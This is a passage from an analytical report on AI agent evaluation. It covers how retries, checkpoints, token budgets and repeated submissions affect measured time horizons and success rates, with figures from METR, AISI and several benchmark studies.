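With one attempt, using the tests gives a slightly lower score than using no selector, because the tests reject some correct solutions. From the second attempt on, best-of-k lies between pass@1 and pass@k, but only because the tests are more likely to accept a correct solution than a wrong one. A selector that is more likely to choose plausible mistakes than correct solutions can score below pass@1 even with many attempts.

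The ceiling is lower on harder tasks. If the agent's chance is 5% instead of 33%, only 19% of the solutions accepted by the same tests are correct, because so many more of the agent's solutions are wrong. Therefore, even if all runs are independent, no number of attempts can multiply the horizon by more than 2^(ln(τ/f)/b). With these tests and a slope of 0.6, that limit is 5.7 times, less than the 6.8 times that four attempts would give with a perfect selector.

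Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that weaker models produce more wrong solutions that pass a limited set of tests. In many cases, even unlimited attempts could not bring a weaker model up to the level of a single attempt by a stronger one. They also assigned a reward to each correct solution and a penalty to each wrong but accepted one, and found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with the cost of compute set to zero. An agent that needs a tenth attempt is probably working on a hard problem, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. If the penalty exceeded the reward, it was sometimes best for a weak model not to try at all.

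Adding more judges doesn't necessarily solve this, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. In a set of mathematics problems Iyengar examined, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

### Restarts and checkpoints

The cost of restarting depends on how the chance of success falls with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate, like decaying atoms. For each minute a person would need for the task, the agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake. Its success rate is then

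p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

and its 50% horizon, h, is also its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

This curve falls faster on long tasks than METR's does, so retries lengthen the horizon less. Two independent attempts would multiply the horizon by 1.8 and six would multiply it by 3.2, compared with 2.8 and 11 on METR's curve. Ord found that the two curves fitted METR's original data about equally well overall, but the multipliers for several attempts depend on success rates well below 50%, where the curves differ most.

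Take a task three half-lives long, which the agent completes with probability 1/8. If it works through the whole task each time and learns only at the end whether it succeeded, it needs eight attempts on average. Each covers three half-lives of work, so the expected total is 24. ("Work" here means the human time for the part of the task that the agent goes through, not the agent's own time.)

If somebody can check the work after each third and save it when it is right, each third succeeds half the time and so takes two attempts on average. The whole task then takes an average of 6 half-lives of work. The advantage grows quickly with task length. A task of six half-lives takes an average of 384 half-lives of work without checkpoints, and 12 with a checkpoint after each half-life.

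Checkpoints save time partly by exposing failures sooner. If every run stopped at its fatal mistake, the three-half-life task would take about 10 half-lives of total running time without checkpoints and 4.3 with them.

Checkpoints also require a task that divides into parts and a reliable way to check each part. METR's typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system. Such a task may have no obvious dividing points because each fix reveals new problems. Errors in the checks accumulate. With the 90% and 20% acceptance rates from the previous example, each saved third of the task would be correct 82% of the time. If the agent never repaired a saved mistake, all three would be correct only 55% of the time.

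Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after new fits to METR's data convinced him that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. The fits used a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter for how the failure rate changes. A value of 1 means a constant rate, and lower values mean a falling one. The fitted value was around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. At 0.6, the agent would complete the task of three half-lives 26% of the time instead of 12.5%, and restarting from scratch would take about 11.5 half-lives of work instead of 24.

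But such fits can't show that the failure rate falls within a task, as Ord noted in a footnote to his original paper. Suppose each task has its own constant failure rate, high for some and low for others. Among long tasks, the agent succeeds mainly on those with low rates, so the combined curve flattens as if the rate were falling. Zhao proves that a mixture of constant rates can produce any curve of METR's form whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon.

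If an agent's failure rate stays constant during each task, succeeding on both of two runs is as hard as succeeding once on a task twice as long, so the pass^2 horizon should be half the ordinary one. In Zhao's estimates for leading models, the ordinary horizon was only 1.2 to 1.7 times as long as the pass^2 horizon. Doubling a task's length therefore seems to hurt an agent more than requiring a second success. This could mean that errors build up during a run, or simply that difficulty for AI grows faster than the time people need. For all five leading models on the original suite, the estimates were evidence against a constant or falling failure rate. But on the enlarged suite, this result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

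Varying the length of the same kind of task tests the constant-rate model more directly. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this with nine AI models and 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of AI model and task, a constant chance of failure per step fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden drop. In the other eight, the success rate stayed high up to some length and then collapsed. The constant-rate model therefore looks reasonable for many tasks taken one at a time, even if a single half-life can't describe an agent across a whole suite.

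Whether the failure rate rises or falls during a run also affects when to give up on it. If the rate falls, a run that is still on track after two hours has better prospects than it would under a constant rate, and it is worth keeping. If the rate rises because errors build up, restarting early is more attractive. In either case, the agent may already have made a fatal mistake that no one has noticed.

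### Token budgets as a cutoff

When a run hits its token budget, nobody knows how it would have ended. Statisticians call such observations censored, as when a patient leaves a medical trial early. A horizon evaluation counts the run as a failure.

Suppose the least tokens an agent needs for a task grow with human time as a · t^c, where a is the requirement for a one-hour task and c describes how fast it grows. A budget of B tokens then rules out every task longer than

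(B / a)^(1/c)

Multiplying the budget by m multiplies this cutoff by m^(1/c). Doubling the budget therefore doubles the length of the longest possible task if c is 1, but increases it by only 41% if c is 2.

Both values of c can describe the same agent, depending on which tokens the evaluator counts. Suppose the agent from the pipeline example needs at least 50 steps for each hour of human work. If the budget counts everything the agent reads and writes, c is close to 2, because the agent rereads a longer context at every step. AISI's 2.5 million tokens would then rule out tasks longer than about 1.4 hours, and METR's 32 million would rule out tasks longer than about 5 hours. If the budget counts only what the model writes, c is 1 and the cutoffs rise to 100 and 1,280 hours, far longer than the tasks in either suite. Compaction also lowers c. The actual relation between human time and tokens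 has to be measured.

If the cutoff is shorter than the agent's unrestricted horizon, the budget largely determines the measured horizon. Two agents that would reach 8 and 16 hours without a limit would both score about 5 hours if they used tokens at the same rate. If the cutoff is longer than the horizon, the budget doesn't change the success rate at the horizon, but it causes extra failures on long tasks, which make the fitted curve steeper and can shift the estimate.

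Researchers at Princeton University found that agents' token use varies widely between runs of the same task, so in practice a budget can stop some runs of a task and not others. Suppose an agent would succeed in half its runs on a task without a budget, and half of those successful runs need more tokens than the budget allows. Its measured success rate then falls to 25%. Some of the runs that hit the limit would have failed anyway, so the share of runs that hit it overstates how much the budget lowers the success rate.

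With a fixed total budget, the evaluator must also choose between one long run and several short ones. If the budget is 32 million tokens, counting reread context, our agent can take 250 steps in a single run. Splitting the budget among four runs allows 124 steps in each, or almost 500 in total, because rereading a shorter context uses fewer tokens. The four runs give the agent more chances at a two-hour task, but each is too short for a four-hour task that the agent could have finished in one long run.

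### The cost of a success

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the expected cost of getting one correct solution as

cost of an attempt / probability of success

If an attempt at the pipeline task costs $5 and succeeds a third of the time, a success costs $15 on average. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that recognising a success costs nothing. If the agent can't do the task at all, the cost is infinite.

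Under Ord's constant-rate model, the cost of a success grows exponentially with task length, while the cost of having a person do the task grows in proportion to length. *agent economics a botec on feasibility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this sharply limits which tasks are worth giving to agents, and that cheaper tokens barely raise the limit. For example, if an agent costs an eighth as much as a person for the same amount of work, the two break even at three half-lives. Halving the agent's price raises the limit to four half-lives, whereas doubling its half-life doubles the limit. But the argument assumes that a failed agent always starts again from nothing. With checkpoints, the cost need only grow in proportion to length.

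Averaging across tasks before applying the formula gives the wrong answer when some tasks are impossible. With METR's thirds, one attempt per task succeeds half the time, so if each attempt costs $5, a success costs $10 on average. If the agent instead retries until it succeeds or has made six attempts, it spends $5 per task on the third it always solves, an average of just under $10 on the middle third, and $30 on the third it never solves. This averages about $15 per task for a success rate of 66%, which is about $23 per success and over $60 for each additional success gained by retrying.

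Each failure is also evidence that the task is impossible. The first attempt has a 50% chance of success. The chance for the next attempt falls to 17% after one failure, 10% after two, and under 6% after three.

The number of attempts worth making depends on the cost of the alternative and the cost of checking each result. If a person would charge $400 for the task, another $5 attempt is worth making as long as its chance of success exceeds 1.25%, which justifies six attempts. But if checking each result takes $50 of someone's time, each attempt costs $55 and its chance of success must exceed 14%, which justifies only two attempts.

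## Experiments that raise the token budget

In AISI's tests on cybersecurity tasks, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million made the time horizons of recent models six or seven times longer. METR once quadrupled a model's budget on its own suite of mostly software tasks, and the model's time horizon barely changed. The two organisations used different tasks, starting budgets and rules for ending a run, so neither result necessarily applies to another benchmark.

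### Twenty times the tokens on cyber tasks

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, reports the larger effect. On the narrow cyber suite, one recent frontier model had an 80% horizon of about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours at 50 million. AISI's estimate for the current frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

AISI doesn't need separate runs for each budget. Like METR in its plot for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it can give agents a large budget and then calculate how they would have scored if it had stopped them earlier. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study mostly by AISI staff, give the formula for the success rate at a budget of B tokens:

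S(B) = (1/N) · Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ B)

Here N is the number of runs, sᵢ is 1 if run i ever succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, and κᵢ is the number of tokens the run had used when it succeeded. The last term is 1 if the run succeeded within the budget and 0 otherwise.

AISI fits a logistic curve to these censored success rates and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. It can repeat the calculation for another budget. The fit penalizes extreme values, which keeps the estimate finite even if a model solves almost every task. A few months earlier, AISI had considered it impossible to calculate horizons without the 2.5-million-token cap.

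Both budgets use the same runs, so luck in one set of runs can't explain the difference between the two horizons. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, rates such paired comparisons as the most credible evidence about budgets. But, as with METR's plot, the agents might have planned differently or submitted sooner if they had known they had only 2.5 million tokens. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure agents' ability, warns that separate runs at each budget can therefore give a different curve, and that nobody knows how large the difference is in practice. If agents adapt to small budgets, AISI's method understates their horizons at 2.5 million tokens and overstates the gain from a larger budget.

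We can compare experiments with different budgets by calculating the elasticity of the horizon:

elasticity = ln(h₂ / h₁) / ln(B₂ / B₁)

where h₁ and h₂ are the horizons at budgets B₁ and B₂. For the single model, it is ln 6 / ln 20, or 0.60. For the frontier estimate, it is ln 7 / ln 20, or 0.65. At an elasticity of 0.6, doubling the budget lengthens the horizon by about half. These are averages over the whole range, so the first few doublings may have helped much more than the last.

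The 14-hour figure is the less certain of the two results at 50 million tokens. It exceeds the length of the suite's longest task, which is 12 hours, so AISI had to extrapolate. An 80% horizon also depends heavily on the type of curve fitted. In a March 2026 analysis of its own results, METR found that reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve raised recent models' 80% horizons by as much as 100%.

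The budget also affects the estimated pace of progress. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every four months at the small budget, they would double every two and a half months at the large one.

A steeper trend means that newer models gained more from the extra tokens. If the trend at 2.5 million tokens had the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI estimated in February, the steeper trend would pull ahead by a factor of 2.9 over a year. If today's frontier gains a factor of seven from the larger budget, the frontier of a year ago would have gained a factor of only about 2.4, which is an elasticity of 0.3.

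AISI had already seen signs of this in a study with Irregular, an AI security company. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests on models released up to November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used compaction or something similar. Agents failed about 8% of AISI's tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens but solved them with 50 million. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones.

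The average run at AISI's limit cost only about $10, and every run cost less than $60. But each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each additional point cost more than the last. On difficult tasks, the cost per success fell at first as the budget grew, then rose when the extra tokens mainly prolonged runs that had already gone wrong.

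AISI found a similar pattern in simulated attacks on whole networks. Its *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau.

Lyptus Research's horizon estimates rose even faster. According to The Decoder, the group measured a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million, an elasticity of 0.76. According to a summary called *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus used the larger budget to rerun the tasks that the model had failed. If so, the model got a second attempt as well as more tokens. A second attempt alone lengthened GPT-5's horizon by a factor of about 1.4 in the estimate based on Zhao's curves. Dividing the increase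 in the horizon by that factor leaves an elasticity of about 0.55, close to AISI's.

### How many tokens a longer task needs

AISI also compared human times with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each task. The comparison covers 211 software tasks from METR (20 models) and 78 of AISI's cyber tasks (11 models). In both suites, the number of tokens grew roughly as a power of human time, a · t^c, with c between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

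This growth is much slower than in the pipeline example, where c was close to 2 because the agent reread an ever longer context. Compaction probably explains some of the difference. AISI's method may also underestimate c, because it includes a task only if some agent solved it within its budget, so the long tasks that need the most tokens are missing.

AISI's own rough examples suggest faster growth. It estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. Even going from 10 million tokens for an hour to a billion for a 40-hour week would require an exponent c of about 1.25. AISI has not yet published the full analysis behind the exponent.

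The exponent still lets us test whether the budget alone determines AISI's horizons. As the previous section showed, multiplying the budget by m multiplies the length of the longest task that fits within it by m^(1/c). With 20 times the tokens, that length would rise 20-fold if c is 1 and about 72-fold if c is 0.7. AISI's horizons rose only six- or sevenfold. The original budget was therefore limiting the models, but with more tokens they increasingly failed for other reasons.

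The ceiling also differs greatly between tasks of similar length. "The Last Ones", one of AISI's simulated networks, takes an expert roughly 20 hours by AISI's latest estimate, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per human hour. Yet Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in the narrow suite within 2.5 million tokens, or at most about 300,000 per human hour.

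Mythos Preview's results also seem hard to reconcile with a frontier horizon of only 2 hours at that budget. This may be because the frontier estimate comes from a fitted trend, and AISI had found that Mythos Preview exceeded that trend. Failures on shorter tasks would also lower the 80% point, even if the model solved every long task.

The wide range of token requirements helps explain why success rates rise smoothly with the budget. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found that, in two agent evaluations, the chance of success on a single task follows an S-shaped curve, with most of the rise in a fairly narrow range of budgets. The average over many tasks rises steadily because different tasks have their steep part at different budgets. For example, if ten tasks need 1, 2, 4, 8 million tokens and so on up to 512 million, each doubling of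 the budget adds one success.

An evaluator who doubles the budget and sees only a small gain therefore can't conclude that the agent has reached its limit, because a few unsolved tasks might each need ten times as many tokens. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive model generations with 20 runs cut off at a million tokens, but they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve.

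### METR's check at 32 million tokens

In February 2026, Nikola Jurkovic of METR compared METR's usual scaffolds with the commercial coding harnesses Claude Code and Codex. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and in METR's simple scaffold. When Jurkovic recalculated the time horizons on randomly resampled data, Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code 50.7% of the time. GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex than in METR's Triframe scaffold only 14.5% of the time, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

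Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 had 16 million. To see whether the commercial harnesses needed more tokens, Jurkovic used METR's method of counting every run that had not finished by a given number of tokens as a failure. Opus 4.5's performance in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by 8 million tokens, so Jurkovic repeated the measurement with 32 million. The preliminary horizon barely changed, whereas with AISI's elasticity of 0.6 it would have become 2.3 times as long.

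The line may have risen because agents submitted late rather than because they needed more tokens. The agents saw how many tokens they had left, so some may have kept checking finished solutions until the budget was nearly gone. With 32 million tokens, they could have checked for longer and submitted the same solutions.

METR's check avoids this problem because it compared separate runs with different budgets, and each agent was told its budget. But it covered only one model in one harness, and METR gave no figures for the preliminary result.

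It does agree with METR's other evidence. In Kwa and colleagues' plots of success against token cost, every model did better with more tokens, but most plateaued far below their limits. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also gained little beyond 5 million tokens. Across these models, METR has found no case on its own suite where a budget above about 10 million tokens made a large difference.

### Other benchmarks

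McFadyen and colleagues applied the same procedure to several fields, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the tasks from that of the scaffold. They tested three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks, with ten runs per task. In half the runs, the agent learned whether each submission was correct. The budgets ranged from 5 to 30 million tokens, including input, output and reasoning. Once the context reached 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced earlier parts with a summary.

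For each benchmark, they estimated a typical budget from published evaluations and measured how much the models gained from larger budgets. TerminalBench has models complete tasks in a computer terminal, and SWE-Bench Pro has them make changes to real software projects. FrontierMath tests advanced mathematics, Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge in many fields, and HealthBench tests answers to medical questions. The last column in the table shows the average gain per tenfold increase in the budget.

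| Benchmark | Typical budget | Larger budget | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

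McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising token budgets beyond typical levels would improve scores little on the two software benchmarks. This seems right for SWE-Bench Pro, but the gain on TerminalBench was small mainly because they raised the budget by only 37%. Relative to the size of the budget increase, the 1.3-point gain was close to FrontierMath's and larger than that on Humanity's Last Exam.

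The starting budget for TerminalBench, 7.3 million tokens, is also unusually large. The benchmark limits time instead of tokens, and 7.3 million tokens corresponds to its longest time limit, 3.3 hours. The median task's limit is 15 minutes, and the researchers' lower estimate of a typical budget is under a million tokens. AISI's July post reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The two results are compatible if most of that gain comes before 7.3 million tokens.

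The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points when agents learned whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they didn't.

These percentage points convert very roughly into horizons. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, raising the success rate from 50% to 62% on tasks of every length near the horizon would make the horizon about 1.8 times as long. A 1.3-point gain would lengthen it by 6%, and a 0.3-point gain by little more than 1%. Even the 12-point gains are therefore small compared with what AISI found on cyber tasks.

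The researchers counted a model as having reached a plateau if, over the last doubling of the budget, its score was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models with data on AISI's narrow cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million. On HealthBench, every model had reached a plateau within 16,000 tokens. The older models reached a plateau earlier than the newer ones on FrontierMath, and there was no clear pattern on SWE-Bench Pro.

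However, one or two lucky runs can decide whether a model meets this standard. One point per tenfold increase in tokens is only 0.3 points per doubling. Each model made 355 runs on the cyber tasks, so two successes between 25 and 50 million tokens were enough to count as continued growth. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs per curve, one late success was enough. The cyber results are more convincing taken together than any one curve, because all ten models kept improving.

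Some plateaus may also come from the stopping rule. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit repeatedly, but ended a run when another model judged three submissions in a row to be essentially the same. On SWE-Bench Pro, when agents got feedback on whether their submissions were correct, only 0.3% of runs used all 30 million tokens. About 69% succeeded, and the other 31% ended because the agent kept repeating itself. A larger budget could hardly have changed these results, although a scaffold that pushed the agent towards a new approach might have. On TerminalBench, 13% of runs used up their budget with correctness feedback and 34% did without it.

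Most published results don't allow this kind of analysis. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues examined for these benchmarks, 42 gave no token limit and 47 gave no time limit.

### What newer models do with more tokens

A newer model can improve its score by solving tasks that older models couldn't, by solving the same tasks more consistently, or by using fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, reliability and efficiency. They count a task as within reach if the model solves it in at least two runs. For tasks within reach, reliability is the share of runs that succeed, and efficiency depends on how many output tokens a successful run uses.

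They estimated the effect of model generation on each measure, controlling for task difficulty. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which included AISI's narrow cyber tasks. Reliability improved on all but HealthBench, and efficiency improved on all but FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam.

The efficiency comparison could be unfair to newer models, because they also solve harder tasks that need more tokens. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only the tasks that every model could solve, and the overall pattern stayed the same.

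Improvements in reach and reliability lengthen a horizon even if no run hits its budget, but improvements in efficiency do so only when the budget stops some runs, as AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens does. Among the six benchmarks, efficiency improved most on AISI's cyber tasks, so part of the progress AISI measures under the cap probably comes from models using fewer tokens. The steeper trend at 50 million tokens depends less on efficiency and more on what the models can eventually solve.

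Although the averages don't show it, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a somewhat different account of newer models. It found a plateau in every release period, and the largest useful budget grew over time, but the gain per token showed no consistent trend. By this account, newer models start from a higher score and can keep improving for longer, but don't necessarily gain more per token. That would still produce AISI's steeper trend at 50 million tokens, because the older models would have stopped improving well before then.

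### Budgets of a billion tokens

None of the budgets so far would be enough for a project that takes a person several months, if token use grows in proportion to human time. *MirrorCode*, which the research institute Epoch AI developed with METR, uses much larger budgets. Agents must rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. Epoch AI believes the most complex of the 25 programs would take an engineer months without AI.

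The original evaluation allowed a billion tokens per attempt, except on the largest programs. The current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days, with three attempts per task. One run on a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251, while Epoch AI estimates that an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which did not meet the benchmark's strict standard for a solution.

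At the rate of 1.5 million tokens per human hour from "The Last Ones", 2 to 17 weeks of work would need about 120 million to a billion tokens. METR's budget of 32 million tokens would cover about 21 hours. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from a single cyber task, but it shows why a budget that is ample for METR's suite could be far too small for MirrorCode.

The tasks also give agents unusually good ways to check their work. Epoch AI lets agents run the original program on any input and compare its output with that of their own program, whereas few real projects come with a working copy of the finished product. Agents can also score their code against visible test cases as often as they like, though about a third of the tests remain hidden.

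The models may also have seen the original source code in training. Epoch AI found that agents rebuilt some programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on others that did. Memorisation therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the results, but it may still have helped.

Agents can fail at long projects even with a large token budget. In SWE-Marathon, a set of 20 large engineering tasks described by ZenML (2026), runs used 31 million tokens on average and as many as 877 million. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, completed only 26% of the tasks.

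### Why AISI and METR disagree

The horizon results differ too much for a single elasticity to describe them:

| Experiment | Token budget | Horizon | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, one recent model | 2.5 to 50 million | 40 minutes to 4 hours | 0.60 |
| AISI, frontier estimate | 2.5 to 50 million | 2 to 14 hours | 0.65 |
| Lyptus, GPT-5.3 Codex | 2 to 10 million | 3.1 to 10.5 hours | 0.76, apparently including a second attempt |
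| METR, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | 8 to 32 million | Barely changed | Close to zero |

The starting budget explains some of the gap. METR started with 8 million tokens, more than three times AISI's 2.5 million, so its agents may already have had most of the tokens that would help them. At 1.5 million tokens per human hour, 8 million would be enough for a task that takes a human a little over five hours. METR had measured a 50% horizon of between four and five hours for Opus 4.5 on its original suite, so a larger budget would mainly have helped with tasks that the model was likely to fail anyway.

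But agents on AISI's tasks kept improving well beyond 8 million tokens, and about 8% of the tasks were solved only after 10 million. Opus 4.5 was among the ten models still improving on AISI's cyber tasks at 50 million tokens, so the difference isn't simply that METR tested an older model. I think this is the best evidence that the benefit of a larger budget depends on the tasks, although the scaffolds also differed.

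Categories like "cyber" and "software" are still too broad to predict the effect of a larger token budget. In *Beyond Success Rate*, a larger budget raised success on Cybench, a set of offensive security tasks, but brought no meaningful improvement on a defensive security benchmark. Even on Cybench, the effect varied considerably.

AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when agents can check their own work. On its narrow cyber tasks, a successful agent finds a hidden piece of text, so it can usually confirm that it has succeeded. An agent repairing software can run its code but may be unable to tell what the hidden tests check, so it can stop at a wrong solution that seems to work, with most of its tokens unused. HealthBench gives agents no tools for checking an answer, and extra tokens barely helped there.

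This can't be the whole explanation, because models gained 8.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam without tools or feedback. That gain may have come from longer reasoning, or from more chances to submit a correct answer, since McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was right.

The length of the longest tasks does not by itself explain why AISI found a larger effect than METR, since METR's suite has 31 tasks of at least eight hours and AISI's has six. A larger budget helps on long tasks only if the agent can solve them, because otherwise the agent uses more tokens and still fails.

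Some tasks also need computing time more than extra thinking. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) raised the time limit for Anthropic's Mythos 5 from 2 to 16 hours, and the model solved 47 of the 49 first-tier tasks, up from 42. The researchers attribute the gains to more time for building and running programs, not to new ability. Raising the token budget while keeping the two-hour limit might not have produced these gains.

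The rules for ending a run may matter as much as the tasks. In METR's usual scaffolds, a run ends when the agent submits, so an agent that submits after 3 million tokens cannot use the rest of its budget, whether that budget was 8 million or 32 million. In the cyber runs that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, AISI told agents whether they had succeeded and let those that had not continue. A larger budget therefore also gave agents more chances to correct a wrong answer, so part of AISI's gain may come from retries.

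## Experiments with resubmission, restarts and parallel attempts

When McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit repeatedly, success rates rose by 6 to 17 percentage points from the first submission to the best level reached. Splitting the same token budget among ten short runs added another 3 to 6 points on coding and mathematics tasks. In both cases a hidden grader picked out the correct answer, and users rarely have such a grader. In two experiments, models had to choose among finished coding attempts. They captured only a quarter of the gain from perfect selection in one and two fifths in the other.

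### Up to 999 answers per run

The experiments that tested larger token budgets on five benchmarks also allowed up to 999 submissions per run. After each submission, the scaffold prompted the agent to consider whether its approach was probably right, and to refine its answer or try something substantially different. In the half of the runs without oracle feedback, the scaffold confirmed that it had saved the answer but didn't indicate whether it was correct. With feedback, a run ended as soon as the agent submitted a correct answer.

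The guard against repeated answers ended a run if the agent kept submitting the same thing, instead of letting it use up its tokens. Every run without feedback ended either this way or by running out of tokens, so none reached the limit of 999.

The table shows how many percentage points the success rate gained between the first submission and the highest level reached. A run counts as a success once any of its submissions is correct.

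| Benchmark | Average gain | Gain without feedback | Gain with oracle feedback | Submissions needed for 90% of the gain (without / with feedback) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.3 | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 / 13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 14.4 | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 / 3 |
| HealthBench | 14.2 | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 / 3 |
| TerminalBench | 10.4 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 / 5 |
| FrontierMath | 6.4 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 / 3 |

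On SWE-Bench Pro, about 53% of runs succeeded on their first submission and 67% on at least one submission. On Humanity's Last Exam, the success rate rose from 24% to 42%.

Oracle feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where it nearly tripled the gain. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions, so agents could not find the right answer by eliminating options. In a check against two stronger models, the grader, GPT-4o-mini, accepted only one of 2,186 wrong submissions. But it also rejected 22 of 184 correct ones, so some of the gain may come from agents rewording an answer that was already right.

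Feedback also had a statistically significant effect on success on SWE-Bench Pro, but not on the other three benchmarks. It seems to help mainly by keeping agents working. Successful runs with feedback did not need reliably fewer submissions than those without it, and on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro they needed slightly more. On TerminalBench, agents reached most of their gain much earlier with feedback, but their final success rate was not significantly higher.

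The first three or four submissions produced most of the gain on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro. After that, agents mostly repeated themselves. The guard ended at least 92% of the runs without feedback on these benchmarks.

Newer models gained less from resubmission without feedback on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, apparently because they solved more tasks with their first answer. There was essentially no trend on SWE-Bench Pro. These results cover only six models, so they are weak evidence either way.

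### Which submission counts

Counting a run as a success if any submission is correct is a best-of-k rule in which the hidden grader selects the best submission. McFadyen and colleagues therefore rescored the runs without feedback, counting only the first submission or only the last. They report that this lowered success rates on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where agents often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. It made no difference on SWE-Bench Pro, because agents that found a correct solution kept it.

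For SWE-Bench Pro, this can only be true of the last submission, since first submissions scored 12.7 points below the best. But it makes the SWE-Bench Pro gain the most useful of the five, because an agent that reviews its work when asked, without any hint from the grader, and then delivers its latest version would get the whole gain. In a small pilot, the researchers also had a language model choose among the answers. This recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, but they give no figures.

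Part of the HealthBench gain probably comes from grading errors. The grader, GPT-4o-mini, gives each answer a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the analysis counts a run as a success if its best score exceeds 0.38. On submissions where two stronger models roughly agreed, GPT-4o-mini's score was more than 0.2 too high 17% of the time and more than 0.2 too low 18% of the time. Taking the best of several noisy scores tends to select one that the grader set too high, so these errors don't cancel out as the researchers argue, though they would in an average. The errors cluster on certain questions, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

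### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one run that could use the whole token budget with two, five or ten runs that shared it equally. They counted a task as solved if any run solved it. The last column shows roughly how many tokens each of the ten runs needed before ten runs did better than one.

| Benchmark | Total budget | One run | Ten runs | Tokens per short run at the crossover |
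|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.3 to 3 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 0.9 to 1 million |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 0.5 to 1 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 22,000 |
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 2,300 |

Restarts helped much more on the two question-answering benchmarks. A new attempt at a question uses few tokens, because the agent has no files to read or programs to run. On the coding and mathematics tasks, each run needs a large number of tokens before it can succeed, and ten runs did better than a single run only at token budgets near the top of the tested range.

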